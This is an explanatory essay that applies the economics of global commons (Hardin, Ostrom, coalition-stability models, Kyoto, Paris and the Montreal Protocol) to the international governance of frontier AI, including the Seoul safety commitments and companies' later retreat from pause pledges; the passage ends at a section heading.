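# Institutions for global commons problems and their use in governing advanced AI

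## The commons problem between states, and where advanced AI fits

A global commons problem arises when states share a resource or a risk, each state gains by using the resource or adding to the risk, and all of them bear the harm. Ocean fisheries, the ozone layer and the climate are the usual examples. A national government can settle such a problem within its own country by passing a law. No world government can do the same between countries, so any arrangement depends on the consent of the states involved. Economists have spent several decades studying which arrangements states would join and then keep. More recently, some scientists have argued that frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, poses the same kind of problem. They reason that the companies and states that build these models keep most of the gains, while a bad enough accident would affect everyone.

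### A pasture with ten herders

Suppose ten herders graze their animals on one field. The more animals there are, the thinner each one grows, so by the end of the summer each animal is worth $220 minus $1 for every animal on the field. If each herder keeps 11, there are 110 in all, each worth $110, and each herder earns $1,210. A total of 110 animals gives the group its highest combined earnings.

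Now one of them adds a twelfth animal, which lowers the value of every animal on the field by a dollar. That herder has 12 animals worth 109 dollars each, or 1,308 dollars, which is 98 more than before. The other nine lose 11 dollars each, 99 in total. The group is a dollar poorer, but the herder who added the animal gained and so has a reason to add another. The others have the same incentive, and the herds stop growing only when each herder has 20 animals. The field then holds 200 animals worth 20 dollars each, and each herder earns 400 dollars, about a third of what they would have earned with restraint. Cutting back alone doesn't help, because a herder who goes down to 19 animals earns 399 dollars.

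The neighbours' 99-dollar loss is an externality, a cost to others that the actor does not take into account. A herder who adds animals while the rest hold back is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden.

Economists classify goods by whether a supplier can exclude people and whether one person's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, led from Oxford, gives an international example of each kind. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can exclude others and each barrel can be used only once. A satellite network is a club good because the operator can exclude non-payers, but an additional user doesn't reduce what others can use. Ocean fish are a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people from catching them and they can be depleted. A stable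 climate is a public good because no country can be excluded from it and one country's enjoyment of it does not reduce another's. A public good is global when its benefits reach every country, whether or not that country paid. People overuse common-pool resources and contribute too little to public goods because they experience only part of the result of their decisions.

### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

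The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this logic famous in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a shared pasture from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all of its value, +1, but bears only a fraction of the group's loss from overgrazing, −1. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Pollution is the same problem in reverse, because people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. Hardin argued that private property can protect a pasture, but that air cannot be fenced, so preventing pollution requires coercive laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it.

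Hardin's main concern was population growth, and he had no faith in appeals to conscience. In a later encyclopaedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he argued that people who ignore such appeals gain an advantage over those who heed them, and that some of those who heed them then see they are losing out and give up their restraint too. He also made a concession in the entry by writing that an "unmanaged commons", rather than every commons, ends in ruin.

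The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying the difference between open access and a governed commons, and won a Nobel prize for this work in 2009. Hardin's pasture is an example of open access, where anyone may use the resource and no rule limits how much. A governed commons has a definite group of users who can exclude outsiders and set limits for themselves. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues accepted that open access leads to degradation but argued that users can escape it, since they have long replaced it with rules of their own.

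Their evidence includes a natural comparison on the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Russia and China had moved herders into settled state collectives, and China later divided the pasture among households. Mongolia let its herders keep their group property and move with the seasons. About three-quarters of the pasture in the Russian part had degraded, compared with more than a third in the Chinese part and a tenth in the Mongolian part. The countries differed in whether herders were settled as well as in who owned the pasture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ownership, but it counts against the view that the state or the market must do better. Irrigation in Nepal allows a more controlled comparison. On 97 systems that farmers owned, fields at the far end of the channels, where water is scarcest, grew the equivalent of 2.37 full seasons of crops a year. On 21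 government systems, most of which had better engineering, the figure was 1.82. Government ownership was still associated with worse water delivery after the analysts controlled for system size, the slope of the land and differences in farmers' incomes.

Hardin was partly right, though. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less the more they all put in. The group earned the most when it put 36 tokens in the shared resource, but self-interested players were predicted to put in 64. Players who could not communicate put in more than 64. Once they could talk, they cut back and earned more, even though nothing bound them to their promises.

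Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and drew out eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share:

1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to them.
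5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to make rules.
8. In larger systems, smaller organisations nest inside bigger ones.

The eighth principle relates to what Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-making centres share the work that a single authority might otherwise do. More than 100 later studies tested the principles, and about two-thirds confirmed them.

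The Swiss village of Törbel illustrates most of them. In 1483 its people agreed in writing how they would use their meadows, forest and water channels, and Swissinfo traces Ostrom's interest in the subject partly to a study of the village by the anthropologist Robert Netting. Only citizens may send animals up to the summer pasture. Each may send a limited number and owes some days of work every year maintaining the pasture. Alpine villages commonly set the limit by winter fodder: a household could graze in summer as many animals as it could feed through the winter. The rule is easy to monitor, because neighbours can see how much hay is in a barn, and it stops anyone from buying cattle in spring, fattening them on common grass and selling them in autumn. The people who make the rules would also suffer if the grass gave out. But Swiss commons were harsh on poorer incomers, who got few rights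 or none. Ostrom and colleagues observe that any method of exclusion decides who gets what, and they expected the same dispute over rights to emit carbon, which usually go to whoever has been emitting longest.

### What changes between states

McGinnis and Ostrom, in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, were hopeful that the design principles for local commons could apply globally, arguing that a village and the international system face the same underlying logic. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examined the principles one by one and was more cautious.

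The boundary principle is the hardest to apply to global resources. Törbel can turn away a stranger's cow, but nobody can exclude a country from the atmosphere, and Stern drops the principle for global resources. Monitoring matters just as much at this scale, but the biggest users hold the best data and have a motive to under-report, so Stern asks for monitors who are independent of the users, whereas villagers watch one another. Graduated penalties need somebody with the authority to impose them, and the parties to a dispute may live under different legal systems or, with climate change, in different centuries. The right to make one's own rules can even do damage here, since a government left to itself can shift the harm from its actions onto foreigners.

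Ostrom and colleagues add that a treaty binds only the states that assent to it, so a reluctant government can demand special privileges in return for joining. Rich and poor countries also want different things from the same resource. And villages can learn from a neighboring village's failure, but there is only one planet to experiment on. Some of these problems are less severe for AI than for climate. Billions of people burn fuel, but only a handful of companies in a few states build frontier models, and Ostrom found cooperation easiest in small groups whose members know one another.

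The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out how far countries would go if each acted alone. Under the rules that grew out of the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, states are sovereign and legally equal, and nobody can make them sign anything. So suppose that each government chooses its climate policy once, looking only to its own national welfare: output, minus the cost of cutting emissions, minus the damage that the world's emissions do at home. It will cut until avoiding one more ton costs as much as that ton would harm the country itself. If damage is proportional to output, then

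country's carbon price = its share of world output × global damage per ton

Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does 50 dollars of damage across the world, and a country with a tenth of world output bears 5 dollars of it. The country will cut every ton that costs less than 5 dollars to avoid. It will keep emitting the tons that would cost between 5 and 50 dollars to avoid, although the world would gain from cutting those too.

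Nordhaus calculates the world average by weighting each country's price by its output, which amounts to adding up the squares of the countries' shares of world output. Ten equal countries give 10 × 0.1², or 10 percent of the efficient price. Differences in country size raise the average a little, because a large country bears more of the damage from its own pollution. With actual sizes the figure is about 12 percent, and a fuller model with 12 regions gives 11 percent. If one country produced half of world output and five others a tenth each, the average would be 30 percent.

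The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that every country has the same emissions per dollar of output, and it leaves out domestic politics. It also assumes that governments decide only once. If they dealt with each other repeatedly, they could in principle use rewards and punishments to reach a better outcome, though Nordhaus doubts that this works with many players. He still considers the result a fair first approximation of climate policy in 2015. It provides a baseline for judging any institution, which is useful to the extent that it moves the world above 12 percent. Forming a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, raises that figure surprisingly little.

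### Three ways in which efforts add up

Avoiding a ton of carbon emissions counts for as much in Chile as in China, because only the total matters. Many other shared goods don't depend on the total. Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into some common protection. The world gets 16 units of protection if their efforts add up, 2 if the protection is only as good as its weakest link, and 9 if only the best single effort counts. If the middle country adds a unit, the sum rises to 17, but the other two measures stay at 2 and 9.

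Blomquist and colleagues apply these three cases to AI. They treat broad safety standards as a matter of combined effort, because developers may move to places with lighter rules if some countries stay out. When the result depends on total effort, everyone is tempted to leave the work to others, so the institution has to divide the burden and deal with those who shirk.

Disease control is the standard weakest-link good, since an outbreak that one country fails to catch can spread to all the rest. Unsafe AI development could work in the same way. Countries are less tempted to free-ride on such goods, because a country that lets its own standard fall also reduces its own protection. The usual problem is that the weakest member lacks money or skill, or does not trust the others to do their part. It therefore makes sense to pay for the weakest member to improve and to inspect every country, while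 a large fund spent on countries that are already careful would be largely wasted. Pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, is also a weakest-link good, because the frontier moves at the speed of whoever holds back least.

A method for proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified would be a best-effort good, because only one laboratory has to find it. Ten half-funded attempts may be worth less than a single good one, so a sensible institution would concentrate money and talent, then make sure that everyone can use the result. But once the method is published, getting every developer to adopt it can again be a weakest-link problem, because some developer will be tempted to leave it out if it makes models slower or more expensive.

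### What is shared in advanced AI

The most obvious candidate for a commons problem in advanced AI is the risk of catastrophe. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and issued a statement. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces it. The scientists wrote that loss of human control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that because the danger is global, AI safety must be treated as a global public good. They asked for an international body to coordinate national safety authorities, for developers to demonstrate to those authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and for research funds that would eventually reach a third of global spending on AI research and development.

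A company that tests a model for longer bears all the expense and delay, while the protection goes to everyone, including its competitors. Governments are in much the same position. By Nordhaus's arithmetic, a country that would suffer a tenth of the damage from an AI disaster has reason to count only that tenth when it decides how strict to be. Blomquist and colleagues also see a more hopeful possibility, drawn from the economist Mancur Olson, that a state with enough at stake may supply a public good for its own benefit and let the rest of the world benefit too. They warn, however, that great powers acting separately in this way may still push each other to move faster.

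Countries might also share safety knowledge. Anyone can apply a testing method without using it up, but its owner can keep it secret, so it is a club good until somebody publishes it. There may be a reason for secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which much safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, better tools for seeing what happens inside a model help its makers supervise it and may also help them build a stronger one. A government that shares such tools with a rival may give away part of its lead. But countries can share shutdown mechanisms, tests for harmful output and accident-reporting procedures fairly safely, and it would be reasonable to begin with those.

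Public trust is more like Hardin's pasture. Every AI company depends on the public's willingness to tolerate the technology, and one company's disaster could use up much of it for all of them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, safety rules grew stricter across the American industry. Companies therefore have a selfish interest in one another's conduct, and the handful of firms at the frontier could in principle police this commons themselves, roughly as villagers do. But trust responds to visible accidents, and the dangers that most worry the Venice group may give little warning.

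Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the commons idea to the data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy that go into AI. Communities already hold some of these jointly, for instance through data cooperatives and openly licensed language models, and Ostrom's eight principles are a natural guide to running them. This is probably the closest fit between Ostrom's work and AI. But this approach concerns access to a useful resource, and does little to restrain a company that owns its own data centres.

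The public-good label also faces political objections, which Blomquist and colleagues take seriously. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may find it easier to avoid theirs. As in the climate negotiations, poorer countries may suspect that the rules will slow their development. These objections are reasons to divide the duties carefully, but they do not undermine the claim that the benefit is shared.

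### The contest for advantage

A deeper objection is that AI is a race for power, and the commons model leaves out the power a state could gain by winning. Blomquist and colleagues note that states may hold back on safety spending if they fear that rivals will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage.

Nordhaus's equations show how much a country can gain by free-riding. If ten equal countries have agreed to the efficient carbon price and one drops out while the others carry on, it saves 99 percent of what it was spending on cutting emissions and suffers extra climate damage worth 18 percent of that spending, for a net gain of 81 percent. The other nine together lose twice as much as it gains. A country can never gain more by leaving than it spent on cutting emissions, so a penalty of that size will always be enough to keep it in. With AI, there may be no such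 limit on the gain. A state that breaks an agreement might gain a lasting military or economic lead, and nobody can say how large a penalty would outweigh that. The states that kept their word could be worse off than if they had never signed.

Hardin's essay opens with the nuclear arms race, in which both sides grew steadily more powerful and less secure, and he presents it as the same class of problem as the pasture.

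Still, the objection is weaker than it seems. A polluting country passes most of the harm on to foreigners and later generations. A state that rushes into an AI catastrophe also ignores the harm to others, but its own loss might be total and might come while the leaders responsible are still in office. If a government thinks racing carries a serious risk of this, a lead is worth much less to it, and it may be glad to hold back if its rivals do. That would make the problem a coordination game, in which each party wants to cooperate if enough of the others do. If the government thinks the danger is remote, the prize for winning matters more, and it won't reach an agreement without heavy penalties for breaking it. Formal models of AI competition depend on much the same comparison between risk and prize. Whether AI is a commons therefore depends partly on what governments believe about the risk,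 and two governments looking at the same technology may well face different strategic problems.

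## The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement: treaties without penalties

Governments have twice tried to limit climate change with a treaty that carried no real penalty for staying out. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the industrial countries accepted binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5 percent below 1990 levels. The European Union agreed to a cut of 8 percent, the United States to 7, and Japan and Canada to 6. Developing countries, including China and India, accepted no limits.

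The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it, let its emissions rise well above its limit, and announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but refused limits for the second period, which began in 2013. The countries that remained bound by their limits met them. Some bought credits from abroad, and the former communist countries needed little effort because their industry had collapsed after 1990. But the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990, and most of the growth came from countries without limits.

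Kyoto did have a penalty on paper. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent. A government could escape this by refusing a limit for the next period, or by leaving the treaty, as Canada did. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1997) distinguishes non-compliance, where a country joins a treaty and breaks it, from free-riding, where it stays out or withdraws. International law has a norm that states keep the treaties they have joined, but no norm obliges them to join, and Kyoto contained nothing to deter free-riding. Barrett thinks free-riding is the real constraint on cooperation. A signatory that breaks a treaty can do no more harm to the others than if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep countries in will also make them comply.

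### How many countries would sign

If nobody can enforce a treaty from outside, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries such a treaty could include, using a model that economists had developed to study cartels. In this model, each country first decides on its own whether to sign. The signatories then choose the abatement (the amount of pollution they cut) that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

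In the standard example all countries are alike, and each one's payoff is

b × total abatement − c × (own abatement)² / 2

Each country gains b from every unit of emissions that any country abates. Abatement gets steadily more expensive, and a country already abating q units pays about cq for the next one. A country acting alone therefore stops when cq equals b, after abating b/c units. In a coalition of k countries, each unit abated is worth kb to the members together, so each member continues until cq equals kb and abates kb/c units.

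Now let one member leave. Measured in units of b/c, its own abatement drops from k to 1. The k − 1 countries still in the coalition have one fewer member to care about, so each of them drops by one unit too. Total abatement falls by 2(k − 1), and this is also what the leaver loses, in units of b²/c. Its costs fall from k²/2 to 1/2, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. It stays only if the saving is no larger than the loss:

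(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) ≤ 0, which simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

That holds only when k is between 1 and 3, so at most three countries sign. With exactly three, each is indifferent between staying and leaving, and economists usually assume that it stays. For ten countries the numbers are:

| Signatories | Abatement by each signatory | Total abatement | Payoff to a signatory | Its payoff if it left |
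|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a treaty, each country abates one unit and earns 9.5. The total of 10 units is a tenth of the ideal, the same share that Nordhaus's formula gives for ten equal countries. The only treaty that lasts has three signatories and raises the total to 16. Every country is a little better off, but the signatories earn only 11.5 each, while the seven outsiders earn 15.5. If all ten signed, each would earn 50, but any one could then earn 81.5 by leaving.

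The problem gets worse with more countries. With 100 countries, three still sign, and the total rises from 100 units to 106 out of a possible 10,000. The figure of three is not a realistic prediction, since dozens of countries accepted limits under Kyoto and real countries are very unequal. But the example illustrates a general pattern, in which a treaty that demands a lot from its members gives each of them a strong reason to stay out.

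### Why repetition does not rescue the treaty

So far each country has decided only once, but real governments deal with each other year after year and can respond to bad behaviour. Suppose all ten countries cooperate, and each threatens to stop permanently if any country cheats. A country that drops to one unit while the others continue earns 90.5 that year instead of 50, a gain of 40.5. After that it earns 9.5 a year instead of 50, a loss of 40.5 every year. Any government that values next year at least half as much as this year would therefore keep cooperating, and in this example this threshold is the same for any number of countries.

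But nobody would carry out the threat. Once one country had cheated, punishing it would mean that the other nine also got only 9.5 a year. They could go back to 50 by forgiving the offender and starting again, and every government knows this in advance. Barrett therefore adds that a threat is credible only if the countries that have to punish would not, as a group, prefer to renegotiate. The more countries there are, the more the punishers harm themselves by acting against a single offender, and beyond some number they won't do it.

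That number depends on the problem. In one example, 100 very patient countries share a problem in which every unit of abatement costs the same. The first unit brings the world a benefit of 100, and each further unit brings less, until nothing is left to gain at 100 units.

| Cost of one unit | Total abatement with no treaty | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Gains from full cooperation (index) |
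|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 67 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 88 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 35 | 102 | 0.21 |

Full cooperation would bring about 99 units in every row. When a unit costs 0.99, countries acting alone do almost nothing, so a treaty could achieve a great deal, but it can sustain cooperation among only 67 countries. All 100 can cooperate only in the last row, where they would have done a third of the work without a treaty and the gains are less than half as large. In a simpler model, Barrett also finds that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it.

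This bears on an old dispute about why states nearly always comply with their treaties. Abram and Antonia Chayes credited a norm of compliance and thought that sanctions hardly mattered. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states comply because they avoid treaties that require much of them. Barrett tested this by assuming that every signatory complies, however much doing so hurts it. Deep cooperation among many countries still failed, because the norm did not stop them from staying out of the treaty.

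### Models with larger coalitions

Other economists have since shown that this pessimism depends on the model's assumptions. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, prove that the limit of three is quite general if benefits are proportional to total abatement, every country would do something on its own, and the cost of an extra unit climbs at a steady or increasing rate. But a country might face rising costs as it replaces coal with gas, and then be able to switch to solar power at a roughly constant price. Where the cost curve flattens out, one more member can lead the whole coalition to cut far more. A country that leaves then ends a lot of abatement, so it has more reason to stay. With suitable costs, a stable coalition can be arbitrarily large.

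An example that Karp and Simon take from Barrett's later work shows how a lower cost of abatement can shrink a coalition. Each of ten countries gains 1 from every unit abated anywhere and can abate one unit at a cost of 6.5. Six countries acting together would gain only 6 per unit, so they would do nothing. Seven would gain 7, so they go ahead, and none of them can leave without the whole effort collapsing. If a new technology cuts the cost to 2.5, three countries are enough to make abatement worthwhile, and the stable coalition shrinks from seven to three. The world's net gain falls from 24.5 to 22.5, although full cooperation would now be worth 75 instead of 35. Karp and Simon show that other kinds of cost reduction enlarge the coalition, and they reject the advice that a successful treaty must have a punishment device. They report that laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction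 that few will join in the simplest version of the game.

Time can also help large coalitions form and last. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) describes several models in which this happens. In one, by Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad, countries invest in green technology that the treaty cannot regulate. They invest little under a short treaty because they fear that the next treaty will demand the most from whoever is best prepared. This gives them a reason to agree on a long treaty. In another, by Eugen Kováč and Klaus Schmidt, countries that fail to agree can try again later, so they may hold out for a large treaty. In a dynamic model by Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph, however, membership shrinks as the pollution builds up.

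In the standard model, a signatory must give every other member's interests as much weight as its own. Colombo and colleagues let it give the others less weight, and find that these looser treaties attract more members and leave everyone better off, but do not last as long. A version of this works in the ten-country example. At full weight, three countries sign, and each abates three units. At half weight, five sign. At a weight of two-ninths, all ten sign and each again abates three units, for a total of 30, compared with 16 under the full-weight treaty. Every country then earns 25.5, which is more than any country earned under the full-weight treaty but only about half of the 50 it would earn under full cooperation.

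### Pledge and review under Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 uses a system that diplomats call pledge and review. Its parties share a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C, but each government decides what it will contribute. It must submit a plan and report on its progress. Every five years it must submit a new plan, which should go further than the last. Other governments can examine and criticise the plan, but they cannot reject it or punish a country that misses its own target.

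Harstad has modelled the bargaining behind such pledges. Each country proposes its own contribution, and the agreement goes ahead if the others accept the whole set. A country will offer enough to stop the others from holding out for more, so it gives their interests some weight, though less than its own. Pledges are therefore smaller than the targets that joint bargaining would produce, but more countries are willing to take part. The ten-country example involves much the same trade-off. Nearly every state joined Paris, including China and India. Investors seem to have expected some effect. Colombo and colleagues report that one clean-energy fund rose 1.4 percent after the agreement, and that shares in the coal company Peabody fell 11.3 percent. This is only slight evidence, because share prices reflect hopes about policy and don't show whether governments will deliver.

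Broad membership has not proved secure either. The United States left in 2020, came back in 2021 and left again in January 2026, without penalty under the treaty either time. In November 2026 the remaining governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for what Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes as the longest climate summit in history. The Turkish and Australian chairs proposed an "Antalya pact" to set the political direction, but the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it lacked a clear reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were unhappy with the lack of progress on money. Governments had promised a year earlier to triple their funding for adaptation by 2035, but according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), they could not agree on the baseline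 for measuring the increase.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write that the EU threatened to walk out and that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its faults. According to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, pointed to Saudi Arabia and Russia, which objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions. The summit needed consensus, so any of these groups could block a text that the rest would have accepted.

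The national pledges remain in force because no pledge under Paris depends on a summit's approval, but the review of those pledges was damaged. Chatterjee and Kung list guidance on what a pledge should contain among the items governments failed to settle, and without common contents it is hard to compare one country's effort with another's. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed a voluntary target to get 35 percent of their final energy from electricity by 2035. Climate cooperation seems to be moving towards smaller groups and easier promises, as one would expect from the theory.

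### The Seoul commitments

AI companies have tried something close to pledge and review. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Four more companies joined later.

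In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to test its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable, and explain how it meant to stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies set the thresholds, though home governments could advise on them "as appropriate". The text named no body to review the results and no consequence for breaking the promise. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and added that regulation would have to accompany them.

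Many companies missed even the deadline for publishing a framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 companies had published one by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not, including all three Chinese ones. The published frameworks rely heavily on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", which require a company to respond in a certain way if a model reaches a certain capability.

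Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for stating, in terms that an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. For measures against losing control of an AI system, the median was 6 percent. The scores cover only the documents, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down. Low scores are also natural in a young industry. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have promised much more than they did.

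Some promises also grew weaker. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI, Elon Musk's company, had changed "would" to "may" in several places between two versions of its framework. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. When companies measure themselves against one another, a company that lowers its standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

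Anthropic went furthest in explaining its retreat. Its 2023 policy had implied that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough, but the February 2026 version dropped this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its strict safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic now starts from looser safeguards and will tighten them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of this to a promise that the company would probably have broken,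 but they worry that others will use it as an excuse to promise less.

In July 2026, an independent panel reviewing nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Companies seem to have been better at keeping easier promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best at labelling AI-made content and worst at protecting their models from theft.

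### A Paris Agreement for AI

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, thinks governments should nevertheless copy the Paris model. In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, she argues that its voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation suit a technology that changes too fast for a classic treaty. She would add common definitions of frontier models, compulsory reporting of accidents and independent testing of dangerous systems. She also wants political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments. Paris has no such bodies, so her proposal is a hybrid of Paris and nuclear arms control.

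Breadth is a good argument for such an agreement. Because pacing is a weakest-link good, a modest deal that included every frontier developer could do more than a strict one that included only the most careful. Voluntary promises can also prepare the way for law. Anthropic (2026) says that its first policy pushed it to build stronger protections against misuse for biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that under the Californian law a company can be fined up to a million dollars for breaking its own framework. That is more than any country risks under Paris, but it is a small sum for a frontier developer. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

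A government can estimate another country's emissions from the fuel that country burns, but nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Anthropic admits that its models have approached its thresholds and that it could not tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the results could no longer show that the danger was low, but they did not prove that it was high. A review can do little if the company itself cannot tell whether it has reached its own limit.

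Partial success may also be worth less in AI than it is for the climate. Every ton of carbon that stays in the ground reduces warming a little, so 30 units of abatement out of 100 are well worth having. If the main danger in AI comes from building one system that nobody can control, developers who show 30 percent of the necessary restraint may only delay that system. A five-year cycle of pledges would also be far too slow, because companies have rewritten their frameworks within months.

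The stable-coalition model is somewhat more encouraging for AI, because it predicts weak cooperation mainly among large numbers of parties, and very few states and companies can build frontier models. In the model, if only three identical parties shared the problem, all three would sign a treaty and cooperate fully. But the model leaves out the lead over rivals that a party might gain by abandoning a deal on AI, which could cause even a three-party treaty to fail. The 2026 proposals to slow AI development face this difficulty, and so would any treaty that relied on goodwill. Negotiators would probably need a penalty from outside the shared problem to hold the parties together, such as the trade restrictions written into the ozone treaty ten years before Kyoto.

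## The Montreal Protocol: trade restrictions and a shared fund

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from the sun's ultraviolet rays. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs last for decades, drift upwards and release chlorine, which breaks ozone apart. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts. As with the climate, each country has a reason to leave cuts in these chemicals to others. But unlike Kyoto and Paris, this treaty makes it costly to stay out and pays poorer countries to take part.

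### How the treaty works

The original text covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. It gives each gas a score for how much ozone a kilogram destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. A country multiplies its tonnage of each gas by that gas's score, and the treaty limits the total for each of the two groups. Limiting totals let countries start with whichever uses were cheapest to give up. The limits apply to production and to consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can work out its figures from factory and customs records.

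Rich countries had to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by 50 percent from mid-1998. These cuts were too small to let the ozone layer recover, but the treaty was easy to tighten. A two-thirds majority can speed up the schedule for any chemical already listed, and the change binds even the parties that voted against it. The parties have preferred consensus, and the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, noted in July 2026 that a vote over a committee seat would be the first failure of consensus in its history. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the rich countries' deadline forward to 1996. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in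 many uses. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they strongly warm the climate.

The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

From 1990, parties to the treaty could not import the controlled chemicals from countries outside it, and from 1993 they could not export them to those countries. They also stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent, but decided this was impractical. A country that had not joined was exempt if it showed that it met the treaty's limits.

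Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years. Their final deadline for CFCs was 2010.

### How the trade ban changes the choice

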